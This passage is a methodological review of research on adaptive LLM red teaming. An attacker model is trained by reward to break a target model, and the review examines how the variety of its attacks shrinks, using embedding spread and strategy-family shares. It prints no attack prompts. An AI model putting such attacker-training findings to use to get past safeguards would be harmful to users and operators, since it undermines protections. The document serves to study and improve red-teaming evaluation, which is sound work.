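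Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the diversity of attacks during training using both an embedding measure and labelled strategy families. In each of three runs, training alternated between an attacker model, which earned a reward only for successful attacks, and the target model. Before training and after each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals.

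Tava measured the average distance between attacks on the same goal, then compared it with the untrained attacker's:

retained spread = (sum over goals of mean distance after training) / (sum over goals of mean distance before training)

Keeping the goals fixed avoids having to measure their variety. At the final checks, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread. The share of goals on which the first attack succeeded against the original target rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

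Some of the fall in spread comes from longer texts. Even before training, pairs of long attacks were closer together than pairs of short ones, and by the end of training the average attack was 1.9, 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length in the three runs. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the attacks retained 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their original spread. The matching is incomplete because the longest group has no upper limit and contains nearly all the later pairs in two of the runs. But in the run where attacks grew by only 16%, the spread fell about as much as in the others, so length is unlikely to be the main cause.

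The evidence for some loss of spread is fairly strong. All the final intervals are below 1, even after matching for length, and at the last update at least 22 of the 25 goals that Tava could compare had less spread than before training. The size of the loss is less certain. Tava decided to stop training after seeing low scores in all three runs, which can make the intervals too optimistic, and the runs all used the same 26 goals.

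In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava examined whether the measure itself could explain the fall and again found that length accounted for only part of it. In every update compared, successful attacks were also less spread out than all valid attacks on the same goals. Evaluators who include failed attacks will therefore tend to overestimate the variety of successful attacks.

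### Similar spread, different families

The mix of families among successful attacks differed greatly between the runs. The table gives the results at the last update, with effective numbers calculated from the published shares.

| Run | Retained spread | Largest family | Effective number of families, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 79% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 63% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 32% | 3.9 |

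The attackers in Runs 1 and 3 narrowed almost equally by the embedding measure, but Run 1 ended up far more concentrated by attack family. One family accounted for 79% of the successes in Run 1, while four families accounted for between 17% and 32% each in Run 3.

The similarities reported by Song and colleagues help to explain this. For attacks on the same goal, the average distance was 1 - 0.717 = 0.283 within a strategy and 1 - 0.649 = 0.351 between strategies. If those distances apply to every pair of families, then

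expected spread = 0.283 + 0.068 × (Gini-Simpson index of the families)

An attacker that used ten families equally would have a spread of 0.344. If it then abandoned nine of them, its spread would fall by only 18%, to 0.283. The other combinations of embedding model and strategy list give losses of up to 27%. Moving from Run 3's mix to Run 1's would lower the spread by only 8% to 12%, which the uncertainty in Tava's scores could easily hide.

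This calculation is rough because Tava used a different embedding model and different attacks. But it suggests that a change in families alone would not produce a loss of nearly 40%. Attacks within the same family probably also became more alike. That can happen whether an attacker relies on one family or four, so the spread can fall by the same amount in both cases.

The two measures also group the attacks differently. Tava calculated the spread separately for each goal but pooled the families over all goals. Suppose an attacker uses four families equally often overall, but only one for each goal. The pooled mix has an effective number of 4, even though each goal has attacks from only one family. If the attacker instead used all four equally on every goal, the spread would be larger but the pooled mix would stay the same.

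The spread and the family mix can only partly check each other. The spread covers all valid attacks on the 26 test goals, while the family mix covers only successful attacks on a separate set of 96 training goals. Both also rely on the same embedding model, which a program used to assign each successful attack to the family with the closest description. People did not check these labels, and an attack that combined several families still received only one label.

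### Did the family mix become narrower?

Tava also pooled the successes of all three runs at different stages. The effective numbers below are again calculated from the published shares. The last column gives the average number of families in a random sample of 20 successes, which allows a comparison at equal sample size.

| Stage | Successes | Largest family | Effective number, order 2 | Families in 20 successes |
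|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20 | 65% | 1.9 | 3 |
| First three training rounds | 541 | 53% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Last three training rounds | 5,616 | 63% | 2.3 | 4.1 |

On these figures, the mix broadened early in training and then narrowed, ending slightly broader than it began. This seems to conflict with the loss of spread, but the figure for the untrained attacker is too uncertain to establish that. Even if the 20 successes were independent, a rough 95% interval for the effective number would run from 1.5 to 3.1, which includes both later values. Successes on the same goal are probably not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes, small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

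The successes also come from different tests, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. The untrained attacker's successes come from the 26 test goals and the original target. The later successes come from the training goals and a target that changed during training. Some families may work better on certain goals or against certain versions of the target. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that a red-teaming result should estimate a quantity defined by a specific threat model, and these two tests estimate different quantities.

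The family that led at the end accounted for 63% of the late successes but none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes. With a sample of 20, its true share could still have been as high as about 14%, which is roughly its share in the first three training rounds. Sampling error could therefore explain the rise from 0% to 14%, but not the later rise to 63%.

The comparison between early and late training is firmer, because both stages use the same goals and the same number of attacks, 13,824 in total. The target still changed between them, and the pooled value of 2.3 hides large differences between runs. The value fell from 2.9 to 2.3 even though five of the seven families had several times as many successes late in training as early on. The other two had very few at either stage. The family that led early on rose from about 290 successes to about 880, while its share of all successes fell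 from 53% to 16%.
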